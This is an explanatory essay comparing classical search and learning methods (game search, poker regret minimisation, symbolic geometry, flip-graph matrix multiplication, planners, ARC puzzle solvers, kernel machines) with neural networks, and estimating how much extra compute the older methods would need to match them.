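A leading AI company's yearly compute would be ten million times what it took to train the AlphaGo of 2016, to the nearest order of magnitude. With two minutes per move instead of five seconds, Crazy Stone would need about 13 million processors to use ten million times its original playing compute, which is expensive but imaginable. If each doubling added 100 points to its rating, it would reach about 4250 and beat the AlphaGo version that defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation. At 50 points per doubling, it would reach about 3090, roughly the level of the AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. At the 33 points per doubling that Pachi gained from additional machines, it would reach 2700, below AlphaGo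 on one machine.

The lower rates are more realistic. Pachi's gains had already fallen to 50 points at the top of the measured range, and using ten million times more compute would require spreading the search over many machines. The calculation also assumes that Crazy Stone would gain as much as Pachi, and it goes far beyond the largest budget Baudiš and Gailly tested. In positions like Huang and Müller's, the gains could almost stop. But programmers with that much hardware would probably have redesigned their programs for it, as they did in chess.

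So simulation search might have matched the first AlphaGo with a huge but affordable increase in compute, but it very probably could not have matched AlphaGo Zero. Kosoy asked about alpha-beta, though, and the answer to that question is almost certainly no. In Go, ten million times more compute adds fewer than six turns of look-ahead, even with perfect pruning, and the program would still need a function to evaluate the positions it reached, which nobody knew how to write.

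### Poker without neural networks

Poker looks harder for a computer than Go in one respect. Players can't see each other's cards, so a program can't simply search from the current position. Its best action also depends on what it would do with other cards. If it bets heavily only when it has a strong hand, opponents will learn to fold.

Counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, deals with this by working out a complete strategy in advance. The program plays against itself for many rounds. A decision point consists of everything a player can see at that moment, namely the player's own cards, the shared cards and the bets so far. At each one, the program keeps a running total of its "regret" for every possible action, which is how much more it would have earned by taking that action than by following its current strategy. It weights these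 amounts by how likely the cards and the opponent's choices are to lead to that point, as if the player had deliberately tried to get there. That is the counterfactual part. In the next round, it chooses each action a with probability

σ(a) = R⁺(a) / Σ R⁺(b)

where R⁺(a) is the total regret for a, or zero if the total is negative, and the sum covers all available actions b.

For example, suppose the program plays rock in rock-paper-scissors and loses one point to paper. Paper would have drawn and scissors would have won a point, so its regret is 1 for paper, 2 for scissors and 0 for rock. Next time it plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If the opponent adapts, the regrets change again. The strategy may keep changing, but in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, its average over all rounds approaches a strategy that no opponent can beat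 in the long run. After T rounds, the amount an opponent could win against this average is at most proportional to 1/√T. Four times as many rounds therefore halve this limit, and the improvement continues until play is essentially perfect.

Michael Bowling and colleagues used a faster variant to create Cepheus, which they presented in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2015). Cepheus plays a two-player form of poker in which the rules fix the size of every bet, which leaves about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points. The calculation took 68 days on 4,800 processor cores, and the compressed strategy filled 11 terabytes. An opponent who knew the strategy perfectly could win on average less than a thousandth of a big blind (the compulsory bet used as the unit of stakes) per hand. That margin is too small for someone to distinguish the strategy from perfect play in a lifetime of games.

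Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can bet any amount, has around 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to store. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Libratus to play it. The program grouped similar hands and similar bets together and solved this simplified game in advance. During play, it recalculated its strategy for the later part of each hand in more detail. In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals and won by an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. It took about 15 million core hours to develop and used 1,400 cores during the match.

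Their next program, Pluribus, played the six-player game in 2019. The theory doesn't guarantee a good strategy with more than two players, but the method still worked. Over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, Pluribus won an average of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. It needed far less computation because it looked only a few actions ahead instead of to the end of the hand. Preparing its strategy took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, and it needed only 28 cores to play.

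If each core performed about 10 billion operations per second, Cepheus used roughly 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, Libratus 5 × 10²⁰ and Pluribus 4 × 10¹⁷. Cepheus and Libratus used less compute than AlphaGo, and Pluribus used about as much as AlexNet. None of the three poker programs used a neural network. DeepStack, which combined a similar method with neural networks, also beat professionals at the two-player game around the same time as Libratus. Superhuman poker therefore didn't require neural networks.

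Poker also shows that some older methods can need far less compute than others. Pluribus played a more complicated game than Libratus with about a thousandth of the computing to prepare. People designed much of these programs, including how they group similar hands, and the programs can only play poker.

### When search is enough

All of these games have exact rules, so a program can generate as many practice games as its compute allows. More compute therefore also produces more data, which it can't do in Kosoy's image question. Games also have clear results, so no person has to judge who won. Go has both of these advantages too, so they can't explain why search without networks did so much worse in Go than in chess and poker.

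A more important difference is whether a program can evaluate unfinished games with little computation. In chess, adding up the pieces and a few other features gives a usable estimate, and deeper search corrects many of its errors. In poker, counterfactual regret minimisation calculates payoffs at the end of each hand, which comes after only a few rounds of betting. In Go, the end is much further away, and neither simple formulas nor crude simulations give reliable estimates of a position.

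The size of a game also matters, but mainly when the game is small enough for a program to store all of it or a good simplification of it. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that checkers is a draw with perfect play, after a calculation that ran on and off for 18 years. For chess, Regan describes 140 terabytes of tables that give perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces. Nobody can make such a table for the full game of chess or for Go. Poker with unlimited bets is also too large to store, but a player loses little by treating a bet of 100 chips like one of 105, which made the simplified version useful. In Go, moving one stone by a single point can decide whether a group lives or dies, so a program that treated similar-looking positions as equal would often be badly wrong.

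## Can search without neural networks match them at mathematics, planning and puzzles?

Many problems outside games also have exact rules and clear results. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, or check whether a delivery plan gets each parcel to its destination, so a program can search for proofs and plans much as it searches for moves in a game. In olympiad geometry, programs without neural networks have beaten a well-known neural system on the same problems.

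### Geometry

The usual test is a set of 30 geometry problems posed from 2000 to 2022 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for secondary-school students. Contestants solved 15.2 on average, silver medallists 22.9 and gold medallists 25.9. Google DeepMind introduced the set in January 2024 along with AlphaGeometry, which combines a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that derives new facts by fixed rules.

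Each deduction rule has the form "if these facts hold, so does this one". For example, if lines 1 and 2 are parallel and lines 2 and 3 are parallel, then lines 1 and 3 are parallel. The engine applies every rule wherever it fits, adds the conclusions to its list of facts, and repeats until it finds no new facts.

Algebraic reasoning finds relations that the rules miss. The engine gives each line a direction d, its angle to the horizontal, and turns facts about angles into equations. If the angle from line 1 to line 2 equals the angle from line 3 to line 4, then

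d₂ − d₁ = d₄ − d₃

If lines 1 and 3 are also parallel, then d₁ = d₃, so d₂ = d₄ and lines 2 and 4 are parallel too. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, finds all such equalities at once, and the engine feeds them back into its rules.

Deduction and algebra together solve only 15 of the 30 problems, because many proofs need a point that isn't in the original diagram. For instance, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, one can add the midpoint of the third side, which splits the triangle into two with matching sides. There are endless points to choose from, and few of them help. AlphaGeometry's language model learned to suggest useful ones by training on 100 million artificial problems that the symbolic engine had helped to generate. DeepMind reported that the combined system solved 25 problems. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad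 Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that one of the published proofs assumes without justification that three points lie on a line, which lowers the score to 24.

Wu's method, which the Chinese mathematician Wu Wenjun developed in the 1970s, needs no extra points because it turns the problem into algebra. For example, to prove that the angle in a semicircle is a right angle, we can place the ends of the diameter at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and the third corner at (x, y). This corner lies on the circle, so x² + y² − 1 = 0. The two sides that meet there are perpendicular if (x + 1)(x − 1) + y² = 0, which multiplies out to the same equation, so the theorem is true. Harder problems produce many equations. Wu's method rearranges them so that each one introduces a single new unknown, then divides the conclusion by each in turn.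 If the final remainder is zero, the theorem holds, except possibly in degenerate cases that the method lists, such as a triangle whose corners all lie on one line.

In DeepMind's comparison, Wu's method solved ten of the 30 problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) ran it again in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, and it solved 15, even though their software couldn't express four of the 30. On a laptop, it solved 14 problems within five seconds each and the other in three minutes. When it failed, it usually ran out of memory within five minutes. Together, Wu's method and the symbolic engine solved 21 problems, a little below the silver medallists' average. Wu's method also solved two problems that AlphaGeometry had missed.

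Duan and colleagues went further with HAGeo, which keeps the deduction and the algebra but chooses extra points by rules of thumb. It calculates the coordinates of everything in the diagram and looks for coincidences, such as a point where three lines meet or a midpoint that happens to lie on an existing circle. Such points are often useful in proofs. In each attempt, HAGeo picks candidates at random over six rounds, adds them to the diagram and runs the engine again. With up to 4,096 attempts per problem, it solved 28 of the 30. An IMO gold medallist checked the proofs.

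| Method | Neural network? | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's method | No | 15 |
| Deduction and algebra | No | 15 |
| Wu's method with deduction and algebra | No | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 24 |
| Deduction and algebra with random extra points | No | 25 |
| HAGeo | No | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Yes | 30 |

The most surprising result in the table is that adding points at random solved 25 problems. AlphaGeometry's developers had solved only 18 with a set of fixed rules for adding points, which made the language model look essential. But Duan and colleagues had also rewritten the symbolic engine, cutting its average time on these problems from 43 seconds to under two. A faster engine can test many more points in the same time, so choosing them well matters less.

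The whole experiment could run for at most one and a half hours on a machine with 64 processor cores. At 10 billion operations per core per second, that comes to about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ operations, less than a hundredth of AlexNet's training compute.

Thirty problems is a small sample, and most of them are fairly easy by olympiad standards. Duan and colleagues therefore collected 409 more, with difficulty ratings from people who had worked on them. With 2,048 attempts per problem, HAGeo solved 263 and adding points at random solved 204. AlphaGeometry solved 177, but this probably understates what it can do, because the researchers had to shrink its search to fit the time limit and it used its own slower engine.

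Four times as many attempts raised HAGeo's score to 287 and the random method's to 218. If the random method kept gaining 14 problems with every fourfold increase, it would need more than 300 times as many attempts to match HAGeo's earlier score of 263. Choosing points well therefore saves a lot of compute, even when the choice follows simple rules. Neither method did well on the 22 hardest problems, of which HAGeo solved two and the random method solved none.

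The best neural systems are still ahead. AlphaGeometry2, which uses several language models, solves all 30 problems in the original set. That set leaves out problems that are hard to express in AlphaGeometry's formal language. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that AlphaGeometry2 solves 84% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for AlphaGeometry. Duan and colleagues give no score for HAGeo on this full set, though it solved the 2024 and 2025 geometry problems in under 20 seconds each. A program without a neural network can therefore reach gold-medal level on the original set with very little compute, but this may not hold for olympiad geometry as a whole.

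### Matrix multiplication

Older search methods have also competed with neural networks at finding faster ways to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. The school method needs 125 multiplications for two 5 × 5 matrices. In 2022 DeepMind presented AlphaTensor, a neural network that learned by trial and error to find methods that need fewer. For arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, it lowered the record for 5 × 5 matrices from 98 to 96.

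Two mathematicians in Austria soon reached 95 without a neural network. Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*, start with any correct method and change it at random in ways that keep it correct. Every such method is a list of products. Each product multiplies a combination a of entries from the first matrix by a combination b from the second, then adds the result to a set of output entries c. Suppose two products in the list use the same a:

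a·b → c  and  a·b′ → c′

The program can replace them with

a·(b + b′) → c  and  a·b′ → c′ − c

The output stays the same because the second product subtracts the extra a·b′ that the first now adds to c. This exchange, called a "flip", doesn't change the number of multiplications. But after enough flips, two products may share both a and b, and the program can then merge them into one. The flip graph has a point for every correct method and a link for every flip or merge, and the search is a random walk through it.

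Unlike a search through arbitrary programs, this walk visits only correct methods, but it can get stuck in a region with no further merges. *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over $\mathbb{F}_2$* (2026) describes how later researchers added a move that makes every method reachable from every other, which led to another record for 5 × 5 matrices. Jakob Moosbauer and Michael Poole then restricted the walk to methods with certain symmetries, which rules out some solutions but leaves a much smaller graph to search. In 2025 they reached 93 multiplications for 5 × 5 matrices, this time for ordinary arithmetic as well.

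AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's program search guided by a language model, matched the flip-graph record of 93 multiplications for 5 × 5 matrices and set new records for several other sizes, including 48 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers. Later that year, Jean-Guillaume Dumas and colleagues published a version of the 4 × 4 method that avoids complex numbers. By the end of 2025, neither approach held all the records. Flip-graph search has since moved to graphics chips, which can run many random walks at once.

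These results show that search could find new mathematics in this area without a neural network, once Kauers and Moosbauer had thought of the flip. The flip applies only to problems of this type, whereas AlphaEvolve can work on any problem whose solutions a program can score. The results don't show how much compute each approach needs to reach the same record.

### Planning

A planner looks for a sequence of actions, such as loading parcels onto trucks and driving them to the right cities, that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Researchers write these problems in PDDL, a formal language that lists the objects, the starting situation, the goal and the available actions. For each action, it also lists the conditions the action requires and the changes it causes. For example, a truck can drive from one city to another if it is in the first and a road connects them, and afterwards it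 is in the second.

Researchers often compare such planners with LAMA, which dates from around 2010. LAMA estimates how far each situation is from the goal by solving an easier problem in which actions never undo anything. It also looks for landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every valid plan. If a parcel has to go from Paris to London by truck, one landmark is that the parcel is in a truck. LAMA first explores the situations that seem closest to the goal and have the fewest landmarks left to reach.

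Language models were poor at planning problems until recently. In 2023, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* reported that GPT-4 solved 106 block-stacking tasks written in the planning language PDDL. When researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, it solved only three. Renaming doesn't affect a search-based planner, which uses only the structure of the problem, so the result suggested that GPT-4 relied on familiar words.

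*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared newer language models with LAMA and two winners of the 2023 International Planning Competition on 360 new tasks of eight types, some of which need plans of more than a thousand steps. A separate program checked every plan from a language model. Each planner had one processor core, 8 gigabytes of memory and 30 minutes per task. Each language model had one attempt and could not use other programs.

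| System | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

With ordinary names, GPT-5 matched LAMA, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026, beat all three planners. Disguised names still lowered every newer model's score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks. In its written reasoning, it often recognised the type of problem despite the disguise, such as the box-pushing game Sokoban from the rules alone. Memory of similar problems may have helped it on those types. However, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total across four other types that it never recognised.

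Results varied widely between types of task. In one where passengers take a lift, each of the three planners solved all 45 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36. In one where someone collects spanners to tighten nuts, Gemini solved all 45 and LAMA only 15. The planners also have different strengths. Adding up the best planner's score on each type of task gives 253, so running all three side by side, on one processor core each, would solve at least that many. The same calculation for all the language models in the study gives 247, so the older methods would have regained the lead.

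The language models also used far more compute. The planner's half hour on one core amounts to about 2 × 10¹³ operations. DeepSeek-R1 needs roughly 7 × 10¹⁰ operations for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model of that size would therefore use about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations to write 65,536 tokens, the limit on Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning in this test. That is more than 250 times the planner's compute, not counting training. Corrêa and colleagues didn't test how much planners gain from more time or memory, but they note that planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

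All 360 tasks were already in PDDL, which suits the planners. If someone describes a delivery problem in an email, LAMA can't start until a person or another program has translated it. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) notes that ordinary language models at the time did better when researchers described planning tasks in words instead of PDDL. Some language models can help translate tasks into PDDL, according to *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025). A planner that relied on one for translation would no longer be purely an older method, though the neural network would do none of the planning.

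### Puzzles with unknown rules

Planning and geometry programs are given the rules of their problems. In 2019 François Chollet, then a Google engineer, introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver has to work out the rules from examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be that objects fall to the bottom, or that the largest shape changes colour. The solver has to apply it to a new grid.

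More than 900 teams entered the first public contest in 2020. The winner, who competed as icecuber, wrote 142 basic transformations by hand, such as rotating a grid or cutting out its largest object. His program tried chains of these transformations and kept the ones that turned every example input into the right output. It solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. The runner-up's program, which used about 50 operations and an evolutionary search, solved nearly as many.

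Without shortcuts, a program with 142 transformations has to test about 20,000 chains of two steps and 400 million chains of four. A thousand times more compute therefore extends the longest chains it can test by less than one and a half steps. At a million operations per test, a leading AI company's annual compute would be enough to test all chains of up to ten steps for a single puzzle. But many more long chains than short ones would fit the puzzle's examples by accident, and the program would still fail if it lacked a transformation that the puzzle's rule needs.

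A wider choice of transformations does help. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the teams in the 2020 contest solved 49% of the hidden puzzles between them, mostly by brute-force search. This is more than double the winner's score, but a single program that combined the teams' methods could score at most 49%, because it would also have to pick the right team's answer for each puzzle.

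For a few years, this kind of search did better than large language models. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) tested icecuber's program, GPT-4 and people on easier puzzles about 16 concepts, such as copying a shape or extending a line to the edge. GPT-4 scored below 30% on all but one concept. Icecuber's program did much better, but still averaged about 40 percentage points below people. Its creator wrote, "Unfortunately, I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI".

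Neural methods overtook it in 2024, when the best contest entries passed 50% by adjusting a network to each puzzle while solving it. At the end of that year, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 88% on a similar set of puzzles, at an estimated cost of $20,000 per puzzle. Compute mattered here too, since the model scored 76% at a setting that cost about $200 per puzzle.

Chollet and colleagues designed ARC-AGI-2 to be harder to solve by brute force. Its puzzles often combine several rules or require many steps that depend on one another. Icecuber's program scored 17.0% on a comparable set of the old puzzles but 1.6% on the new ones. Neural systems did hardly better at first. The version of o3 that scored 53% on the old puzzles scored 3% on the new ones, and Chollet and colleagues regard anything below 5% as noise. But a team from Nvidia reached 24% later in 2025 with a fairly small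 network, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports 95.0% for the model of that name.

Some of that gain may come from practice. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the contests, believes that recent models have trained on many similar puzzles. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) cites a Gemini model that used the right colour names for the numbers in a puzzle without being told which number meant which colour. Icecuber's program can't benefit from practice because it has no way to learn new transformations from old puzzles.

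### Exploring unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small video games that come without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The Foundation held a preview contest in the summer of 2025 with three public games and three hidden ones. A small neural network that learned which actions changed the picture won first place. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes the third-place program, which used no learning.

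Their program builds a map of the game in which each distinct picture is a point and each action is an arrow to the picture that follows. In some games the player can click on any of 4,096 pixels, so the program first divides the picture into areas of one colour and tries the ones that look most like buttons. When it has tried every promising action at one point, it takes the shortest known route to a point where some remain untried. It ignores the on-screen count of remaining moves, since otherwise every picture would look new.

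With 4,000 actions per game, this map-building program completed 19 of the 52 levels, ten of them in the hidden games. A program that used GPT-4.1 completed five hidden levels under about the same limit, one fewer than random play. With up to 96,000 actions per game, the map-building program reached 30 levels. In the official contest, a bug limited it to 12 hidden levels, compared with 16 in later runs. More exploration clearly helped, but the program failed on later levels that had too many possible situations to map.

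When the Foundation released the full test in March 2026, it changed the scoring to penalise such exploration. If people need h actions for a level and a program needs a, the program scores (h/a)² for that level, with a small bonus for using fewer actions than people. A program that needs ten times as many actions as people therefore scores 1%. In official tests, the program must also stop after five times the typical human number of actions. Computation between actions doesn't lower the score, so a program may use any amount of compute on each move, but it can't use that compute to try out moves in the real game. As with MC-AIXI, extra planning helps little until the program has learned a good model from limited experience.

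The best language model at the launch scored 0.5%. Six months later, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory. The preview results can't be compared directly with these because both the games and the scoring changed. But a method that needs thousands of actions to map a game would score close to zero under the new rules.

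### Formal languages and exact checks

Search without neural networks did best where people had supplied a compact language for the problem and a fast, exact test of the answer. The language keeps the number of candidates small. If a geometry diagram offers 50 promising points, there are about 16 billion ways to choose six in order, roughly the number of possible 34-bit programs. Many of those choices lead to a proof, so a few thousand attempts can be enough, and the program can stop once an answer passes the test. ARC-AGI-1 has a weaker test, since a rule can fit every example and still be wrong, and the older methods solved far fewer of its puzzles.

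Exact tests help neural networks too. AlphaGeometry learned from problems that its symbolic engine had solved, and several neural provers trained on proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. But newer networks can work without a formal language. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that DeepMind's systems came within one point of a gold medal at the 2024 olympiad using formal proofs. In 2025, models from Google and OpenAI reached gold using proofs in ordinary language, each solving five of the six problems.

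Older programs have proved theorems that mathematicians could not. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP settled the Robbins conjecture, a question from the 1930s about the laws of logic, after about eight days of computing. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. Their search showed that this is possible up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. It took only two days on 800 processor cores because the program could rule out enormous groups of colourings at once. Both questions can be written in a few lines of formal language, and stating or checking the answers required no new concepts.

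Problems in research mathematics are rarely so easy to set up for search. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, states its questions in words and draws on many fields. A grading program can check the final answer, but the solver can't use that check while working. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last one that no AI system had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

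The olympiad systems that *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* lists all use neural networks, and the classical results above cover much narrower questions than FrontierMath. An older program might still solve some FrontierMath problems, but a person would first have to translate each one into a formal language, and often also choose the definitions and intermediate results to search over. More compute would speed up the search but would not do this preparation.

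## Could older learning methods have matched neural networks on images and tables?

An image classifier has to learn from labelled examples because there is no exact test for what a photograph shows, as there is for whether a proof is valid. Kosoy asked whether support vector machines, given much more compute, could match the best of these classifiers. Support vector machines are a type of kernel machine, and researchers have given other kernel machines far more compute than anyone used in 2012.

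### How a kernel machine predicts

A kernel is a formula k(x, x′) for how similar two examples are. The Gaussian kernel, a common choice, adds up the squared differences between matching pixels and converts a small total into a similarity near 1 and a large total into one near 0. To classify a new picture x, the machine calculates its similarity to each of the n training pictures and adds these up with a weight for each:

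f(x) = α₁·k(x, x₁) + … + αₙ·k(x, xₙ)

In kernel regression, the simplest version, training means finding the weights that give the right answer on every training picture. With n training pictures, this means solving n simultaneous equations. Suppose there are two training pictures, a cat labelled +1 and a dog labelled −1, and each has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.5 to the other. The equations for their weights are α₁ + 0.5·α₂ = 1 and 0.5·α₁ + α₂ = −1, so α₁ = 2 and α₂ = −2. A new picture with a similarity of 0.8 to the cat and 0.6 to the dog scores 2 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.4. The score is positive, so the prediction is "cat". A support vector machine uses the same kind of sum to predict, but its weights are set by a different rule, which makes many of them zero.

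The results depend heavily on the kernel. If a cat in a picture moves a few pixels to the left, nearly every pixel changes, and the Gaussian kernel treats the two pictures as almost unrelated. In 2012, the usual remedy was to convert each picture into a better description before comparing it with others.

### The 2012 ImageNet contest

The 2012 ImageNet contest supplied about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and a program could make five guesses for each test picture. ImageNet's official results describe a typical older system, from the University of Oxford, which measured the edges and colours in many small patches of a picture. Two lists of 135,000 numbers each, called Fisher vectors, summarised how these patches differed from typical ones. Support vector machines learned to separate the categories using these lists. The team's basic version had an error rate of 27.3%.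 The best entry without a neural network, from a Japanese team called ISI, also used Fisher vectors and had an error rate of 26.2%.

AlexNet's error rate was 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training pictures. It had 60 million adjustable numbers and trained directly on the pixels for about a week, using two Nvidia graphics chips (GPUs). In ImageNet's later analysis, AlexNet beat ISI in nearly all categories.

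The contest didn't give every team the same compute. A French team entered two versions of an older system, one that described each picture with about 64,000 numbers and one that used about a million. The larger version reduced the error from 33.4% to 27.1%. If every further 16-fold increase had cut the error by the same proportion, descriptions about 700 times longer would have matched AlexNet. But two entries can't establish a trend, and making a description of the same edges and colours longer must eventually stop adding information. Adding layers was a better way to use the compute. In 2013, some of the Oxford researchers stacked Fisher vectors in several layers and reported results competitive with the neural networks of the time. More compute might therefore have brought the older systems close to AlexNet, but by 2021 image classifiers were far more accurate than AlexNet.

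### What the calculation costs

For the contest's 1.28 million pictures, the table of similarities has about 1.6 trillion entries. Solving the equations exactly takes about n³/3 operations, where n is the number of pictures. That comes to about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, one and a half times AlexNet's training compute. This is a small calculation today, although the table takes up about 13 terabytes.

The compute needed rises steeply with the number of examples. With 10¹³ examples, roughly the number of words a large language model learns from, the exact solution would take about 3 × 10³⁸ operations, or ten billion times a leading AI company's annual compute. Approximate methods need much less compute, but the table itself would have 10²⁶ entries.

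For pictures, most of the computation goes into calculating a good similarity. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten categories. Filling in the whole table of similarities takes less than one GPU minute with the Gaussian kernel and around 300 GPU hours with one of the best kernels, at least 18,000 times as long. The better kernel lowers the error from around 40% to 10%. It is slow because it compares every pixel of one picture with every pixel of the other. ImageNet pictures are usually 224 pixels wide instead of 32, so comparing two of them takes 2,401 times as much work.

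ImageNet also has about 455 times as many pairs of pictures as CIFAR-10. Together, these factors give about 330 million GPU hours, compared with 246 million for training Grok 4, probably on much faster chips. A leading company has enough compute for that. But CoAtNet, the 2021 image classifier, was first trained on about 3 billion labelled pictures. With that many pictures, solving the equations would take about a quarter of the company's annual compute, and calculating the similarities would take tens of thousands of years' worth.

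### Kernels that copy neural networks

The expensive kernels are recent, and their designers took them from neural networks. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, worked with the neural tangent kernel, which describes what happens when a network's layers become infinitely wide. The wider a network is, the less each of its adjustable numbers has to change during training. In the limit, the way its output responds to small changes stays as it was at the random start. The similarity of two pictures is then

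k(x, x′) = E[ Σ (∂f(x)/∂θⱼ) · (∂f(x′)/∂θⱼ) ]

where the sum covers every adjustable number θⱼ, ∂f(x)/∂θⱼ is how much the output for picture x changes when θⱼ increases slightly, and E is the average over random starts. Two pictures are similar if the changes that raise the output for one also raise it for the other. Arora and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide network, fully trained by gradient descent, makes almost the same predictions as kernel regression with this formula. The kernel therefore shows what a network's structure can achieve if it never learns new features.

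Shankar, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Kernels Without Tangents*, found a simpler method that worked better. They applied the steps of a small convolutional network, such as comparing neighbouring patches and averaging the results, directly to the table of similarities. Adlam and colleagues later used a similar kernel with more compute. The accuracy table compares these kernels with networks of the same design on CIFAR-10.

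| Kernel | Source | Kernel | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Shankar and colleagues | 57.4% | – |
| Convolutional tangent kernel, 11 layers | Arora and colleagues | 77.4% | 82.9% |
| Kernel without tangents, plus mirror images | Shankar and colleagues | 89.8% | 93.4% |
| Similar kernel, 20 versions of each picture | Adlam and colleagues | 91.2% | 96.0% |

The kernels improved a lot, mostly because of the networks' structure. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee 2020) found that kernels beat networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, but lost to convolutional ones. In Arora and colleagues' tests of convolutional designs, however, the kernel won against the three-layer network, by 70.5% to 63.8%, but lost to deeper networks.

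Kernels also depended more on preprocessing designed by people. Shankar and colleagues first removed correlations between nearby pixels in the images. Without this step, the accuracy of a five-layer kernel fell from 85.8% to 77.7%, while the corresponding neural network lost only two percentage points.

Kernel machines also need much more computation to use data augmentation, which means training on slightly altered copies of the pictures. A network can train on a new variation each time it returns to a picture, with almost no extra computation, but a kernel machine has to treat each copy as a new example. According to Shankar and colleagues, 100 copies of each picture would make the table of similarities between pictures 10,000 times larger and solving the equations perhaps a million times slower.

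Adlam and colleagues used many GPUs at once to test whether this explained the gap. With 20 versions of each picture, their kernel had an error of 8.8%, compared with 10.2% for Shankar and colleagues' kernel with two versions. That took about a hundred times as many comparisons. If each further hundredfold increase reduced the error by the same proportion, matching the network's 4% would take about 50 billion times as much compute as the 20-version kernel used. This is a crude projection from two slightly different kernels, but it suggests that adding more versions won't close the gap on its own. The gap was wider on a newer and harder set of test pictures, where the kernel classified 79.4% correctly and the network 89.8%.

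New pictures helped more than altered copies. Adlam and colleagues also trained kernels on up to 5 million artificial pictures in the style of CIFAR-10. With 1.6 million of them, a kernel reached 89.5% on artificial test pictures. ResNet-18, a standard neural network, had reached 89.4% in earlier work. The kernels kept improving as they were given more examples, with no sign of a limit. However, a neural network had generated the artificial pictures, so the kernels still depended on one for their data.

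The answer to Kosoy's question is therefore probably no. On the same training data, kernels with a fixed similarity measure remain less accurate than good convolutional networks, even with thousands of times more compute. They might catch up with many more labelled examples, but at the scale of the best classifiers they would need far more than a "not-crazy" compute advantage. The Gaussian kernel, which was not derived from neural networks, is much less accurate than the convolutional networks on these pictures.

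### Why a fixed kernel needs more examples

A simple example shows how a fixed kernel can fail for lack of data, regardless of compute. Suppose each input consists of d = 100 random bits. The label depends on only k = 5 of them, and is +1 if an even number of those five are 1s and −1 otherwise. The learner doesn't know which five bits matter, and there are about 75 million possible sets of five, each giving a different rule.

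A kernel machine's prediction is a weighted sum of n patterns, k(x, x₁) to k(x, xₙ), one for each training example. The labels affect only the weights, not the patterns. Over all possible inputs, the 75 million rules are completely uncorrelated with one another, and a mixture of n patterns can reproduce at most n uncorrelated rules perfectly, or more of them partially. On average, then, the machine can capture at most a share

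n / (number of possible rules)

of the rule it is trying to learn. With a million examples, that is about 1.3%. The number of rules grows roughly like dᵏ, and so does the number of examples that a fixed kernel needs. The argument holds for any kernel that people choose before seeing the labels, with any amount of compute.

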